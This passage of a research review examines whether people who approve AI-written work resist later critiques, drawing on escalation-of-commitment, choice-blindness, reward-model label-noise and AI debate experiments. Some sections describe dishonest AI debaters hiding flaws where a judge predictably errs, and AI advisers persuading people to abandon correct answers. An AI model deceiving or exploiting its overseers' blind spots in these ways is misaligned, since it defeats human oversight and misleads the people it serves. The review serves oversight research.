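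Schultze and colleagues accept that preferences play a part, and cite 2009 work by Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey that uses preferences to explain the effect of responsibility. If that explanation is right, much of what looks like commitment bias in these experiments is confirmation bias, and it would be as strong in an engineer who merely liked the refund function as in one who had approved it. An experimenter could separate the two biases by asking people who inherit a decision what they would have chosen, then comparing those who would have made the same choice with the people who actually made it.

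### Rewards for standing firm

Economic models of reputation suggest that people also have reason to keep a verdict because others think less of those who change theirs. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) tested whether observers reward people for persisting. They recruited 3,888 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of 2,620, after excluding those who misunderstood the instructions.

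In the first experiment, participants read about a chief executive whose company had finished 90% of a new product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive spent the remaining money and finished the inferior product, and others read that the executive stopped. Participants rated the executive who carried on higher for integrity and benevolence. The difference in ratings of ability was about half as large and could have been due to chance.

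The second experiment let observers act on these opinions with real money. Each observer received a small bonus and could send any part of it to a person they believed had faced the executive's decision. The researchers tripled whatever the observer sent, and the recipient could return a share. Observers sent an average of 60% of their bonus to people who had carried on and 47% to people who had stopped, a difference of 29% when calculated from the unrounded figures.

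The trust was justified. In the third experiment, participants made the executive's decision themselves and then chose what share of any money they would return. Those who carried on with the product returned 35%, compared with 31% for those who stopped.

Dorison and colleagues also told some of these participants that the observer would see their decision, and told others that it would stay private. This made no detectable difference to how many carried on. The odds of carrying on were 5% higher when the decision was public, with a margin of error from 16% lower to 32% higher.

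The finding is evidence against the simple explanation that people escalate purely to impress whoever is watching, but it does not rule out subtler ones. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people have absorbed others' standards so thoroughly that they follow those standards even when alone. In Falk and Zimmermann's model, people can similarly be their own audience. The test was also mild, since the observer was an anonymous stranger, the sums were small, and participants read about the earlier spending instead of deciding on it. An engineer who withdraws an approval in front of a manager has more to lose than these participants did.

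In the models of Prendergast and Stole and of Falk and Zimmermann, consistency makes people look skilled, whereas Dorison and colleagues' observers mostly thought that persistent people were honest and kind. Umphres (2020), in *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making*, did find that persistence could make people look skilled. Across four experiments and a replication with 2,754 people, observers rated decision makers as more competent if they continued after an earlier investment, and less competent if they went ahead without one.

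These rewards could discourage reviewers from withdrawing approvals even if making the second review private would change little. On a Georgetown McDonough School of Business page, Dorison describes later work with Ariella Kristal in which leaders could avoid losing trust by pledging in advance to change course if a specific event occurred.

### Commitment without an investment

Other experiments have tested whether merely stating a judgment makes people stick to it. These are closer to the refund function example, because the engineer approved the function without putting money into it.

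In the oldest of these experiments, the social psychologists Deutsch and Gerard (1955) used a task in which people say which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The answer is usually obvious, but the other members of the group agree on a wrong one, and many people go along with them. Deutsch and Gerard had some participants write down their own judgment before hearing anyone else's. Some signed the sheet and expected to hand it in, some expected to throw it away, and some wrote on a child's erasable pad and wiped it clean after each judgment. Writing the answer on a sheet made people much less likely to follow the group, even when they expected to throw the sheet away. Writing it on the erasable pad had a weaker effect.

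This is good evidence that a private commitment can hold people to a judgment, but not that commitment makes them less accurate. The participants' first answers were mostly right and the group was wrong, so sticking with those answers kept participants from switching to wrong ones. An engineer who had written down "handles discounts correctly" after a thorough test would be protected in the same way from a mistaken critique.

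In Falk and Zimmermann's 2018 experiments, writing down a first estimate made people's final beliefs less accurate. The tendency to stand by a statement therefore harms people who still have something to learn, but it helps those whose first judgment was better than what follows. A reviewer cannot know in advance which situation applies.

Experiments on perception rule out almost every other explanation for the effect. Bronfman and colleagues (2015), in *Decisions Reduce Sensitivity to Subsequent Information*, showed people a series of numbers and asked them to estimate the average. Partway through each series, people either had to make a choice about the numbers so far or just press a button. After making a choice, they gave less weight to the numbers that followed, and their estimates got worse. Nobody had invested anything or had a reputation to protect, and the whole process took seconds.

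Bronfman and colleagues concluded that people give less weight to later evidence after making a choice. Similarly, an engineer who gives every objection half its proper weight can still change their mind, but will do so late.

Talluri and colleagues (2018) found a more selective effect. Their participants watched two patterns of moving dots, said which way the first was drifting relative to a reference line, and then estimated the average direction of both. They gave more weight to the second pattern if it agreed with what they had just said. This result is closer to Rabin and Schrag's model, because mixed evidence could leave a person more confident in a wrong choice. However, the participants underweighted contrary evidence rather than mistaking it for support.

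Umphres describes mixed findings in research on perception and on more complex judgments. Some studies find that people keep gathering evidence fairly after a choice, which makes their confidence more accurate, while others find that people favour what they chose.

Experiments by Umphres and Julia Minson suggest a further effect that would occur between the two reviews. People who made a series of difficult estimates, such as the weights of zoo animals in photographs, became less confident as they went along, even though the items came in random order. Umphres and Minson propose that people forget their doubts about earlier answers, so those answers seem more certain in hindsight and each new one feels less certain by comparison. If reviewers forget their doubts in the same way, the engineer will remember the approval as better founded than it was.

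### From investing to approving

Most differences between a reviewer's situation and an investor's should make the reviewer less inclined to stick with the first decision. The engineer has spent an hour or two on the refund function, and none of their own money. Soman (2001) found that people give less weight to time they have already spent than to money. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) revisit that study in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*. Martens and Orzen's results also suggest that people react differently to bad news about their own decisions partly because they personally lose something. A reviewer who loses nothing from a mistaken approval may find the mistake easier to admit.

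Keeping an approval also requires no action. An approved function stays in use until someone withdraws it, whereas the executive in Staw's case has to hand over more money to continue. In *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, Feldman and Wong (2018) found that people tended to be more inclined to continue a project when continuing required action, even though doing nothing is easier. Their participants imagined that they had started a project to develop a device that hides planes from radar, and then learned that a rival had brought out a better one. For some, the project would end unless they authorised more money, and for others it would continue unless they ordered a stop.

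In the first experiment, people who had to act to continue rated their willingness to continue at 57 out of 100, compared with 40 for those who had to act to stop. The gap was about half as large in the later experiments, and averaged 0.37 standard deviations over all four. After bad news, people seem to prefer taking action, whether that means continuing or stopping. For a reviewer, the obvious action is to withdraw the approval, so the engineer may be more willing to reconsider than Staw's students were. But every participant had supposedly started the project, so these experiments don't show whether people treat their own decisions differently from other people's.

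A reviewer's past mistakes may matter too. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having persisted with a failing project affects later escalation differently from having abandoned a promising one. An engineer who remembers wrongly withdrawing an approval might respond to the next critique differently from one who remembers leaving a fault in place.

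The second decision in the investment experiments has no correct answer, which limits how far their results apply to reviewing. Schultze and colleagues wrote equally strong reports for and against investing, so neither group could be right or wrong about the division. A review of the refund function does have a correct answer, because the function either overpays or doesn't. The experiments can show that people who made a decision lean towards it, but not how many faulty approvals would survive a second review.

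Ambiguity also helps make escalation possible. Schultze and colleagues point out that results in the typical case are bad enough to worry about but not bad enough to settle the matter, and that people escalate less when further information makes the failure plain. The engineer can hardly interpret a failed test of the refund function favorably. It is much easier for an engineer to keep believing an AI-written argument they approved that a new model is safe, because a critic can usually offer only a reason to doubt it.

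## Experiments in which people endorse an AI answer and then examine it

Recchia and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could see whether people who leaned towards a mistaken AI answer moved away from it after checking it. The students in Staw's case never learned which division deserved the money.

The 106 participants, all freelancers based in the UK, each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban (a constructed language), and each had two possible answers. Participants first stated how likely they thought each answer was to be right. They then read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and stated a revised probability. They gave a final probability after about 20 minutes of online research without AI. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions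 (75%) correctly.

Participants were almost guessing at first. The average log-odds they gave the correct answer corresponded to a probability of about 54%. After about 16 hours of research per person, they favoured the correct answer 74% of the time, no better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting everything GPT-4 wrote.

Half of the participants also received six research questions for each answer, which GPT-4 had written to help them check it. They scored 73%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions about GPT-4's twelve wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. People who had the questions gained as much confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers as the other participants did, and less confidence in its right ones.

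Recchia and colleagues suspect that deference also explains a well-known result from 2022, in which people working with an AI model outscored both the model and people working alone. Someone who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answer to the rest can beat the model without examining its reasoning. In the transcripts for a test of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter on average (4.5 turns) than those that ended in a wrong one (5.6). Recchia and colleagues also ran a preliminary experiment with harder questions, in which people who discussed the questions with an older model got 69% right, while the model alone got 75%.

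### Rising confidence in wrong answers

Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped them somewhat to tell the two apart.

The falling-confidence test applies to the twelve wrong answers. If people weigh evidence correctly, their average confidence in false claims should not rise, whatever they believed at first. This also holds for the log-odds that Recchia and colleagues report, because evidence multiplies the odds of a false claim by a factor that averages one, and the average logarithm of such a factor is never above zero. Participants' confidence in the wrong answers rose, so they failed the test.

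The failure is less conclusive than the number of participants suggests, because they all judged the same twelve wrong answers. If the most prominent web page on a surgical question is misleading, most people who search will find it and may reasonably become more confident in the same wrong answer. Such accidents should average out over hundreds of questions, but twelve may be too few.

Misleading pages may also have been unusually common for these questions. GPT-4 learned from text much like the text participants searched, so a widespread online mistake could have appeared in both its answer and their search results. A participant who treated the search as an independent check on GPT-4 would then have mistaken the repeated error for confirmation.

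In the group without research questions, participants more than doubled the odds they gave to the correct answer during the research. This does not by itself show that they learned which answers were wrong, because when an AI is usually right, people can raise these odds on average by becoming surer of everything it says. If participants had doubled the odds of every answer GPT-4 gave, their log-odds for the correct answer would have risen by 0.69 on 36 questions and fallen by 0.69 on 12, an average rise of 0.35.

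### What an unsuccessful search is worth

Participants often wrote that they had become more confident because their research had not contradicted GPT-4. One participant found nothing that disputed a wrong answer and wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, and the evidence is stronger if the search was likely to expose a mistake. Suppose a participant is 75% sure of GPT-4's answer. If the answer is wrong, 20 minutes of research has a 10% chance of proving it wrong, and if it is right, no such proof exists. A search that finds nothing should raise the participant's confidence only to 77%. If the participant thinks the search had a 60% chance of exposing a mistake, their confidence will rise to 88%.

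When the answer is wrong, this participant finds the proof one time in ten and drops to zero confidence, and the other nine times ends at 88%. Average confidence in wrong answers rises from 75% to 79%, when it should fall to 69%. Confidence in right answers rises to 88%. Overrating one's skill at searching can therefore produce both main results, a rise for wrong answers and a larger rise for right ones, without any loyalty to GPT-4 or to an earlier verdict.

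Trust in the AI could also have contributed. One participant who struggled with a legal question wrote that they leaned towards GPT-4's answer because AI is right more often than not. That is a good reason to believe the answer on first reading it, but participants had already had the chance to account for it when they revised their probability. If GPT-4's record justifies odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, counting it again after an inconclusive search gives 9 to 1, or 90%.

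These data show commitment less clearly. Participants recorded a revised probability before they began their research, and they may have wanted the research to confirm it. But moving a slider to 80% is a weaker endorsement than approving code for use, and all participants had to give a probability. Recchia and colleagues call the effect confirmation bias, which requires only that participants already believed the answer.

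A further experiment could separate these explanations. Some participants, chosen at random, would submit a verdict before researching the answer, while others would only read it for the same length of time. A difference between the two groups would be evidence of commitment. The researchers could measure trust in AI by telling some participants that a person had written the answer. They could also ask all participants how often they expected to catch a mistake, and compare that with how often they did.

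### Defending a choice one did not make

Much of an approval's effect on a person might come from their belief that they gave it. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this by telling people they had made choices they had not made.

Wu recruited 50 people for what looked like an ordinary annotation job. Each person picked the better response in 20 pairs of AI responses. For half of the pairs, a second page then showed one response under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked them to explain why they had picked it. For four of these pairs, the page instead showed the response they had rejected. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%).

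The method comes from experiments that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005. People chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped some of the choices before asking people to explain them. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, according to Wu, and gave detailed and confident reasons for choices they had not made. In later work on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversed answers. Swapped face preferences could carry over into later choices, and some people changed how they intended to vote after experimenters secretly reversed their political answers.

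Only some of Wu's participants adopted the choice attributed to them. AI raters compared each explanation with both responses in the pair. In 21% of the swapped cases, people gave reasons that fitted the response they had rejected. One person had chosen a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet. In 34.5% of cases the reasons fitted the response the person had chosen, and in 35.5% they were too vague to fit either ("Good response. I like it").

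Nine participants who raised no objection during the task described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. The 91% figure measures how often people did not object, so it overstates how often they failed to notice.

These results suggest that, in a second review, people may supply reasons for an approval recorded under their name even if they never gave it. Yet participants were so weakly committed to their real verdicts that they did not object to most swaps. If the engineer's records listed a rejected function as approved, the engineer might defend it, but might just as easily accept a record saying that they had rejected the refund function.

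Both implications apply best to close calls. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so many of them probably had no strong preference to forget. An engineer who spent two hours testing a function would be harder to fool. Explaining a choice on a form is also much easier than defending it against a colleague's critique, and Wu's participants faced no critiques.

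### Assigning approvals at random

No experiment described here randomly assigned people to approve AI work and then compared them with people who had not. *Still Stuck in the Mud* (von Weinrich, Schmidt and Flatten, 2025) examines a related question, how advice from algorithms affects escalation of commitment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) cites it as work on escalation when people and AI collaborate. But receiving an algorithm's advice is different from having approved its work, which is the reviewer's situation.

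The missing experiment could use choice blindness to make some reviewers believe they had approved a function, since an experimenter can't make them sincerely approve one. Reviewers would judge a large batch of similar functions. Some days later, each would receive a correct critique of a function that they had found hard to judge and had narrowly rejected. The experimenter would show some of them, chosen at random, a record listing them as the approver, and show others a record listing a colleague.

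If the first group accepted the critique less often, the cause would have to be their belief that they had given the approval themselves. Trouche and colleagues did the reverse when they presented people's own arguments as somebody else's. The experiment would miss any effect of the act of approving, such as an effect of the effort spent writing a justification at the time. The researchers would also have to keep reviewers who noticed the false record in the analysis, because dropping them would leave only people with poor memories or weak opinions.

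### Errors in the record of human choices

Developers use choices like those of Wu's annotators to train reward models, which score an AI system's responses to guide its training. To measure the effect of wrong labels, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels in a public dataset and trained reward models on it. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a small model's scores for preferred and rejected responses. Halving the gap for a model about 23 times larger required reversing 33%.

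The usual check, the small model's accuracy at picking the preferred response, would hardly have revealed the problem. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, and by 4.5 with 30% reversed. Reversals among the closest pairs did far more harm than the same number among the clearest ones. Reversing half of the labels left no information about preferences in the data, and choosing the response with the highest score then worked no better than choosing at random. The scores of the selected responses still rose as the number of candidates grew, so anyone who watched only the scores would think the responses were improving.

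The 91% figure suggests that asking annotators to confirm their own records would be a poor way to find corrupted labels. It does not estimate how many labels are wrong, because the swaps in the human experiment changed only what annotators saw after making their choice and did not corrupt any labels. Wu mentions a real case, a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and people discovered the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release.

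Replacing annotators with AI judges brings other problems. Wu calmly and falsely told 15 models that they had preferred the other response. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4% to 33% of cases. When Wu described the choice correctly and urged the models to reconsider, they gave in far more often, at a median rate of 91% across the 13 models that received the proper form of this test.

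### How easily people approve in the first place

An engineer has an approval to defend only if they missed the fault in the first review. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) examined what makes people accept wrong AI suggestions. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves so that they could control which ones were wrong.

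Half of the participants could reject a figure with a click, while the other half also had to type in the correct figure. Those who had to type rejected fewer of the wrong figures, but also fewer of the correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), though this difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. The extra work seems to have made people less willing to object without making them worse at judging the figures.

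Withdrawing an approval usually takes much more work than typing a number in an experiment. If an engineer who approved a refund function agrees that it is faulty, somebody will have to repair it, recalculate a month of refunds and correct the revenue report. The engineer might resist a good critique to avoid that work, even with no attachment to the earlier verdict. A colleague facing the same work might also resist the critique, so a fair comparison between original and fresh reviewers must give both groups the same amount of work if they find a fault.

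Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues measured. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about AI and automation. Those who were more favourable to AI accepted more wrong figures. The sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall.

People who approve a faulty output will include more AI enthusiasts than people who reject it, and enthusiasts might be slower to believe a critique of any AI work. Unless researchers measure attitudes beforehand or assign approvals at random, they could mistake the effect of this enthusiasm for commitment bias.

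Detection also depended on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. The refund fault is closer to this last type, since the engineer has to know how a discount on a whole order should affect the price of each item. If reviewers approve such errors because they don't understand the rule, they may also fail to understand a correct critique, and commitment would again have nothing to do with that failure.

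Paying a bonus to the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. Participants who began with three correct figures treated the remaining seven in much the same way as those who began with three wrong ones. However, participants were not told which of their first verdicts were right, so someone who had accepted three wrong figures had no reason to become more careful.

### Losing trust after seeing mistakes

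People often rely less on an AI system after they see it fail. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described what they called algorithm aversion. People who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when it outperformed human judgment, and were more forgiving of human mistakes.

Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman argue in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* that people's reaction to a mistake depends largely on how obvious it is. In experiments with a predictive model and a language model, people avoided the models more after blatant mistakes than after mistakes that were just as wrong but harder to spot. They reacted in much the same way to a human adviser who had made a blatant mistake.

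People can lose less trust in an AI tool than its errors seem to justify. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool failing on one, three or five of ten diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool kept failing at the rate they had seen, using it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. From one failure to five, that value fell by 20 cents, while the average bid fell by 6.

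Ten examples are not many, so participants had some reason to change their beliefs less than this. But the 240 participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also changed their beliefs about an AI's accuracy by less than Bayes' rule required. They carried their impressions from one task into the next, even when the tasks were unrelated.

Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to do more damage than failures on complicated ones, but found no significant difference. This does not necessarily conflict with the work on blatant mistakes. Participants could see which attempts had failed, so no mistake was hard to spot.

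A reviewer who approved faulty work has not yet recognised the mistake. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when nobody points mistakes out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In their third experiment, 420 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then received advice from an AI on five of them. On the first four, the AI always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. The fifth was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the AI always argued that the student was wrong.

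Some students learned the correct answer after each piece of advice and others did not. The table shows how many of those who discussed the fifth question with the AI gave up their correct answer.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Student learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Student did not | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the correct answers became much warier of an AI that had misled them. Students who didn't learn the answers were not protected by seeing four wrong arguments in a row, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. The engineer who approved the refund function is in a similar position until someone shows that it overpays. Even then, any other approved functions whose faults the engineer hasn't discovered still count as evidence that the agent is reliable.

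### When people abandon their own answers

The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment had chosen the right answer, recorded it and said that they were nearly certain of it. After discussing the question with the AI for at most five minutes, 42% switched to the wrong answer. When the AI only said that the wrong answer was correct, without arguing for it, 17% switched. All of these changes were harmful reversals, and they suggest that recording a judgment does not reliably commit people to it.

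In a fourth experiment, AI and human advisers had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65%.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which confident people also revised their estimates. Its 377 participants looked at photographs and estimated the chance that the person in each was over 21, then received an AI's verdict and could revise the estimate. When the AI contradicted participants who were nearly certain, they changed their estimates more, on average, than participants who were unsure. Under Bayes' rule, they should have changed them less. A verdict that is three times as likely for someone over 21 should move a person from 50% to 75%, but from 5% to only about 14%. Some of the nearly certain participants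 may have given an extreme estimate without much thought and then welcomed the chance to correct it.

Both experiments suggest that an AI's argument often influences people more than any commitment to their first answer does. Neither rules out an effect of commitment, because neither had a comparison group that gave no first answer. In both, the AI argued against the person's recorded answer. In a second review of AI work, the AI's argument is more likely to favour the earlier verdict, because the AI that wrote the work can also defend it. If the engineer shows the colleague's critique to the agent that wrote the refund function, and the agent fluently explains why the critique is mistaken, the engineer has a persuasive argument for the approval as well as a commitment to it.

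## Debate experiments: whether judges change their first verdict

When the agent that wrote the refund function defends it, the engineer hears a skilled argument for only one side. In a debate, a skilled advocate would also argue for the colleague's critique.

Debate works only if the better argument can change a judge's mind. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) warned that human judges might not be good enough. They imagined one judge who is biased but adjusts when a debater points the bias out, and another who accepts misleading evidence and rejects any argument against it. An honest debater can win over the first judge, but AI systems trained to win would learn to exploit the second judge's bias, so debate would make matters worse. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works only with judges above some threshold of ability, but they did not know whether people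 are above it.

The more recent *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a protocol that gives a human judge much less to examine. One AI system breaks a claim down into smaller claims. If the original claim is false, the opposing system can efficiently find a flawed smaller claim and show it to the judge, who still has to recognise the flaw.

Errors that a debater can predict are especially dangerous. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show that systematic errors by judges could allow dishonest debaters to win. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 5% of flawed claims. A dishonest debater that hides its flaw in a random place will get it past the judge one time in 20. If the debater can choose from 20 places and knows which ones this judge would miss, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will work.

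An engineer's past approvals could provide such a place. If commitment bias makes the engineer slow to doubt approved code, a dishonest debater would benefit from resting its argument on that code. Nobody has measured how large this weakness is. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name biased judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. They complain that researchers have hardly examined the psychology of the judgments that AI training depends on.

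The early experiments with human judges mostly studied questions other than whether judges change their first verdict. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues described their 2019 work at OpenAI on getting correct answers from experts when the person asking is not an expert. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had people judge debates about science-fiction stories that only the AI debaters could read. People who have not read a story have little reason to prefer either answer, so these debates mainly supplied missing information and did not have to overcome an existing opinion.

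### When a consultant disagrees

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which many people had already made up their minds. They recruited 68 judges in the United States, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

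Each session began with a factual claim, for example that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical ones. The judge called the claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The judge then spent three rounds questioning either two AI debaters or a single AI consultant, which argued for the right answer about half the time. The AI systems could cite sources, but the judge could not read these for themselves. The judge then gave a final verdict.

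There were 448 sessions of each kind. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

The consultancy sessions reveal more about first verdicts because the consultant sometimes argued for the judge's first answer and sometimes against it. The table shows how often the judges changed their minds in each case.

| | Wrong first verdicts corrected | Right first verdicts reversed |
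|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued against the verdict | 62 of 83 (74.7%) | 71 of 140 (50.7%) |
| Consultant argued for the verdict | 17 of 90 (18.9%) | 14 of 135 (10.4%) |

When a consultant disagreed with their first verdict, judges changed it 60% of the time. They changed it more often when the consultant was right than when the consultant was wrong, but half of the judges who had been right at first still abandoned their correct verdict.

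These figures are hard to reconcile with Rahman and colleagues' claim that disagreement "frequently triggers resistance". When the consultant disagreed, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7% because judges abandoned 71 right verdicts and corrected only 62 wrong ones. Judges with mainstream views lost the most accuracy, dropping from 65.5% to 52.6%. They also resisted less, changing their verdict in 66% of these sessions, compared with 52% for the sceptics.

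Mainstream judges also appear to fail the falling-confidence test. When people weigh evidence correctly, their average confidence in the truth never falls, but consultancy lowered these judges' average by 12.6 points, a result at the edge of statistical significance. They changed their minds too often for stubbornness to explain the drop, and they seem to have trusted the consultant too much.

First verdicts still mattered. When the consultant was right, 90% of judges who had agreed with it from the start ended up right, compared with 75% of those who had disagreed. When it was wrong, 81% of those who had agreed ended up wrong, compared with 51% of those who had disagreed. Any commitment to the first verdict would contribute to these gaps of 15 and 30 points, but so would whatever led the judges to different first verdicts, such as what they already knew about masks.

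### How debate improved accuracy

Rahman and colleagues ran the debates after the consultancies, with 51 of the 68 judges, whom they had picked for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. These judges had also practiced questioning an AI system that might be arguing for a falsehood. Either the selection or the practice could have made them harder to mislead than the judges in the consultancies.

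The experiment by Carro and colleagues avoids this problem because each participant was in only one condition. They collected 507 human judgments across five conditions, on subjects that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and controlled nuclear fusion. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for instance that humans have or have not built supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements, one true and one false, and rated their confidence. In the basic debate condition, they read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

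By design, about half of the participants in each condition held the wrong general belief, and the false specific statement fitted that belief. This helps explain why only 41.3% were right before the debate. Afterwards, 57.6% were right (53 of 92), which is not clearly better than guessing. Debate helped people who started out worse than chance, but it did not make them reliable. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance.

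Separating corrections from harmful reversals gives a similar picture in both experiments.

| | Wrong first verdicts corrected | Right first verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

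Debate did better than consultancy because judges kept more of their correct first verdicts. In a debate, one debater always defends the judge's first answer, whereas a consultant who disagrees with the judge goes unopposed. Judges whose first verdict was wrong heard the right answer defended in every debate, but they also heard a rebuttal. In consultancies they heard it defended only about half the time, but without a rebuttal, and they corrected about as many verdicts as in debates.

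This is less encouraging for an engineer with commitment bias than the overall accuracy figures are. Under consultancy, the judges' more damaging mistake was giving up right answers too easily, and debate reduced it. A reviewer who sticks to a mistaken approval has the opposite problem, and neither experiment gives much reason to think debate would solve it better than a single correct critique would.

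In Carro and colleagues' debate condition, people whose general belief was wrong were about as likely to correct a wrong verdict as people whose general belief was right. The first group corrected 13 of 36 wrong verdicts, and the second corrected 6 of 18. If confirmation bias were strong, the first group should have done worse. But the numbers are small, and few participants are likely to have cared much about mirror-image molecules, so stronger beliefs might have produced a difference.

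Confidence rose in both conditions, as it did during the solo research in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. It rose from 58 to 68 out of 100 with debate. The rise was larger with consultancy, from 57 to 73, even though people heard only one side and their accuracy did not improve.

### Confident judges who stayed wrong

The best sign of stubbornness in these experiments is that confident judges in Rahman and colleagues' debates were less likely to correct a wrong verdict. Judges who initially reported low confidence (up to 40 out of 100) corrected 16 of 26 wrong verdicts (61.5%). Those with moderate confidence corrected 35 of 70 (50%), and those with confidence of 70 or more corrected 23 of 69 (33.3%).

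Commitment could produce this pattern, but so could correct use of Bayes' rule. Suppose the arguments in a debate favour the right answer by three to one. A judge who began 60% sure of the wrong answer should end up 67% sure of the right one and switch. A judge who began 90% sure of the wrong answer should still be 75% sure of it. Both judges gave the arguments the same, correct weight, but only the first changed the verdict.

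The confident judges had slightly better grounds for their first verdicts, about 70% of which were right, compared with 57% for judges with low confidence. But the confident judges had all rated their confidence at 70 or more, and many presumably much higher, so they were probably overconfident on average. Stating a verdict may have made the judges surer of it, which would delay a correction even if they weighed the new arguments fairly. However, they gave the verdict and the confidence rating together, so there is no earlier rating to compare with.

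The results for right verdicts are inconclusive. Either commitment or ordinary confidence should make confident judges more likely to keep these verdicts too, but under debate they abandoned 13% of them, compared with 12% for unconfident judges. The 12% is only 4 changes out of 34, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Under consultancy, where judges changed their minds more often, confident judges gave up fewer verdicts, both right and wrong.

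Carro and colleagues also found that less confident judges gained about 4 to 5 percentage points more from debate than more confident ones, whichever cutoff the researchers used to separate low from high confidence. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Confidence after the debate was more informative. Across the basic debate condition and the conditions with group discussion, 61% of judges were right after the debate. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more, 74% were right. A team could therefore give more weight to reviewers who are still confident after hearing both sides, although about a quarter of these confident judges were wrong.

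### From one question to a related one

An engineer who accepts that the refund function overpays should also doubt the revenue report that relies on it. Carro and colleagues tested for something like this by asking some participants a different question after the debate than before it. A participant might read a debate about whether the United States restricted supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, then have to say whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. The second question should be easier for someone who had been convinced by the debate that supersonic airliners existed.

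Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over, because accuracy on the second question was almost the same as in the condition where the question did not change. However, the margin of error on that comparison runs from about 13 points worse to 15 points better, and 58.4% is not significantly above chance. Some participants may also have found the second question easier. The result therefore doesn't establish whether the benefit carries over.

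Even a clear result would only partly apply to the engineer. The debaters were told to argue throughout from their side's general belief, so each debate addressed the point that linked the two questions. A critique of the refund function, however, might never mention the revenue report.

### Voting and discussion

Irving and Askell suggested that teams might judge better than individuals, but noted that a majority vote can amplify bad judgment as well as good. A majority vote of three independent judges will be right 61% of the time if each judge is right 57.6% of the time, but 37% of the time if each is right 41.3% of the time.

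Carro and colleagues examined voting by forming 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The members never met, and the researchers worked out afterwards how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%, the highest for any method they tried with people.

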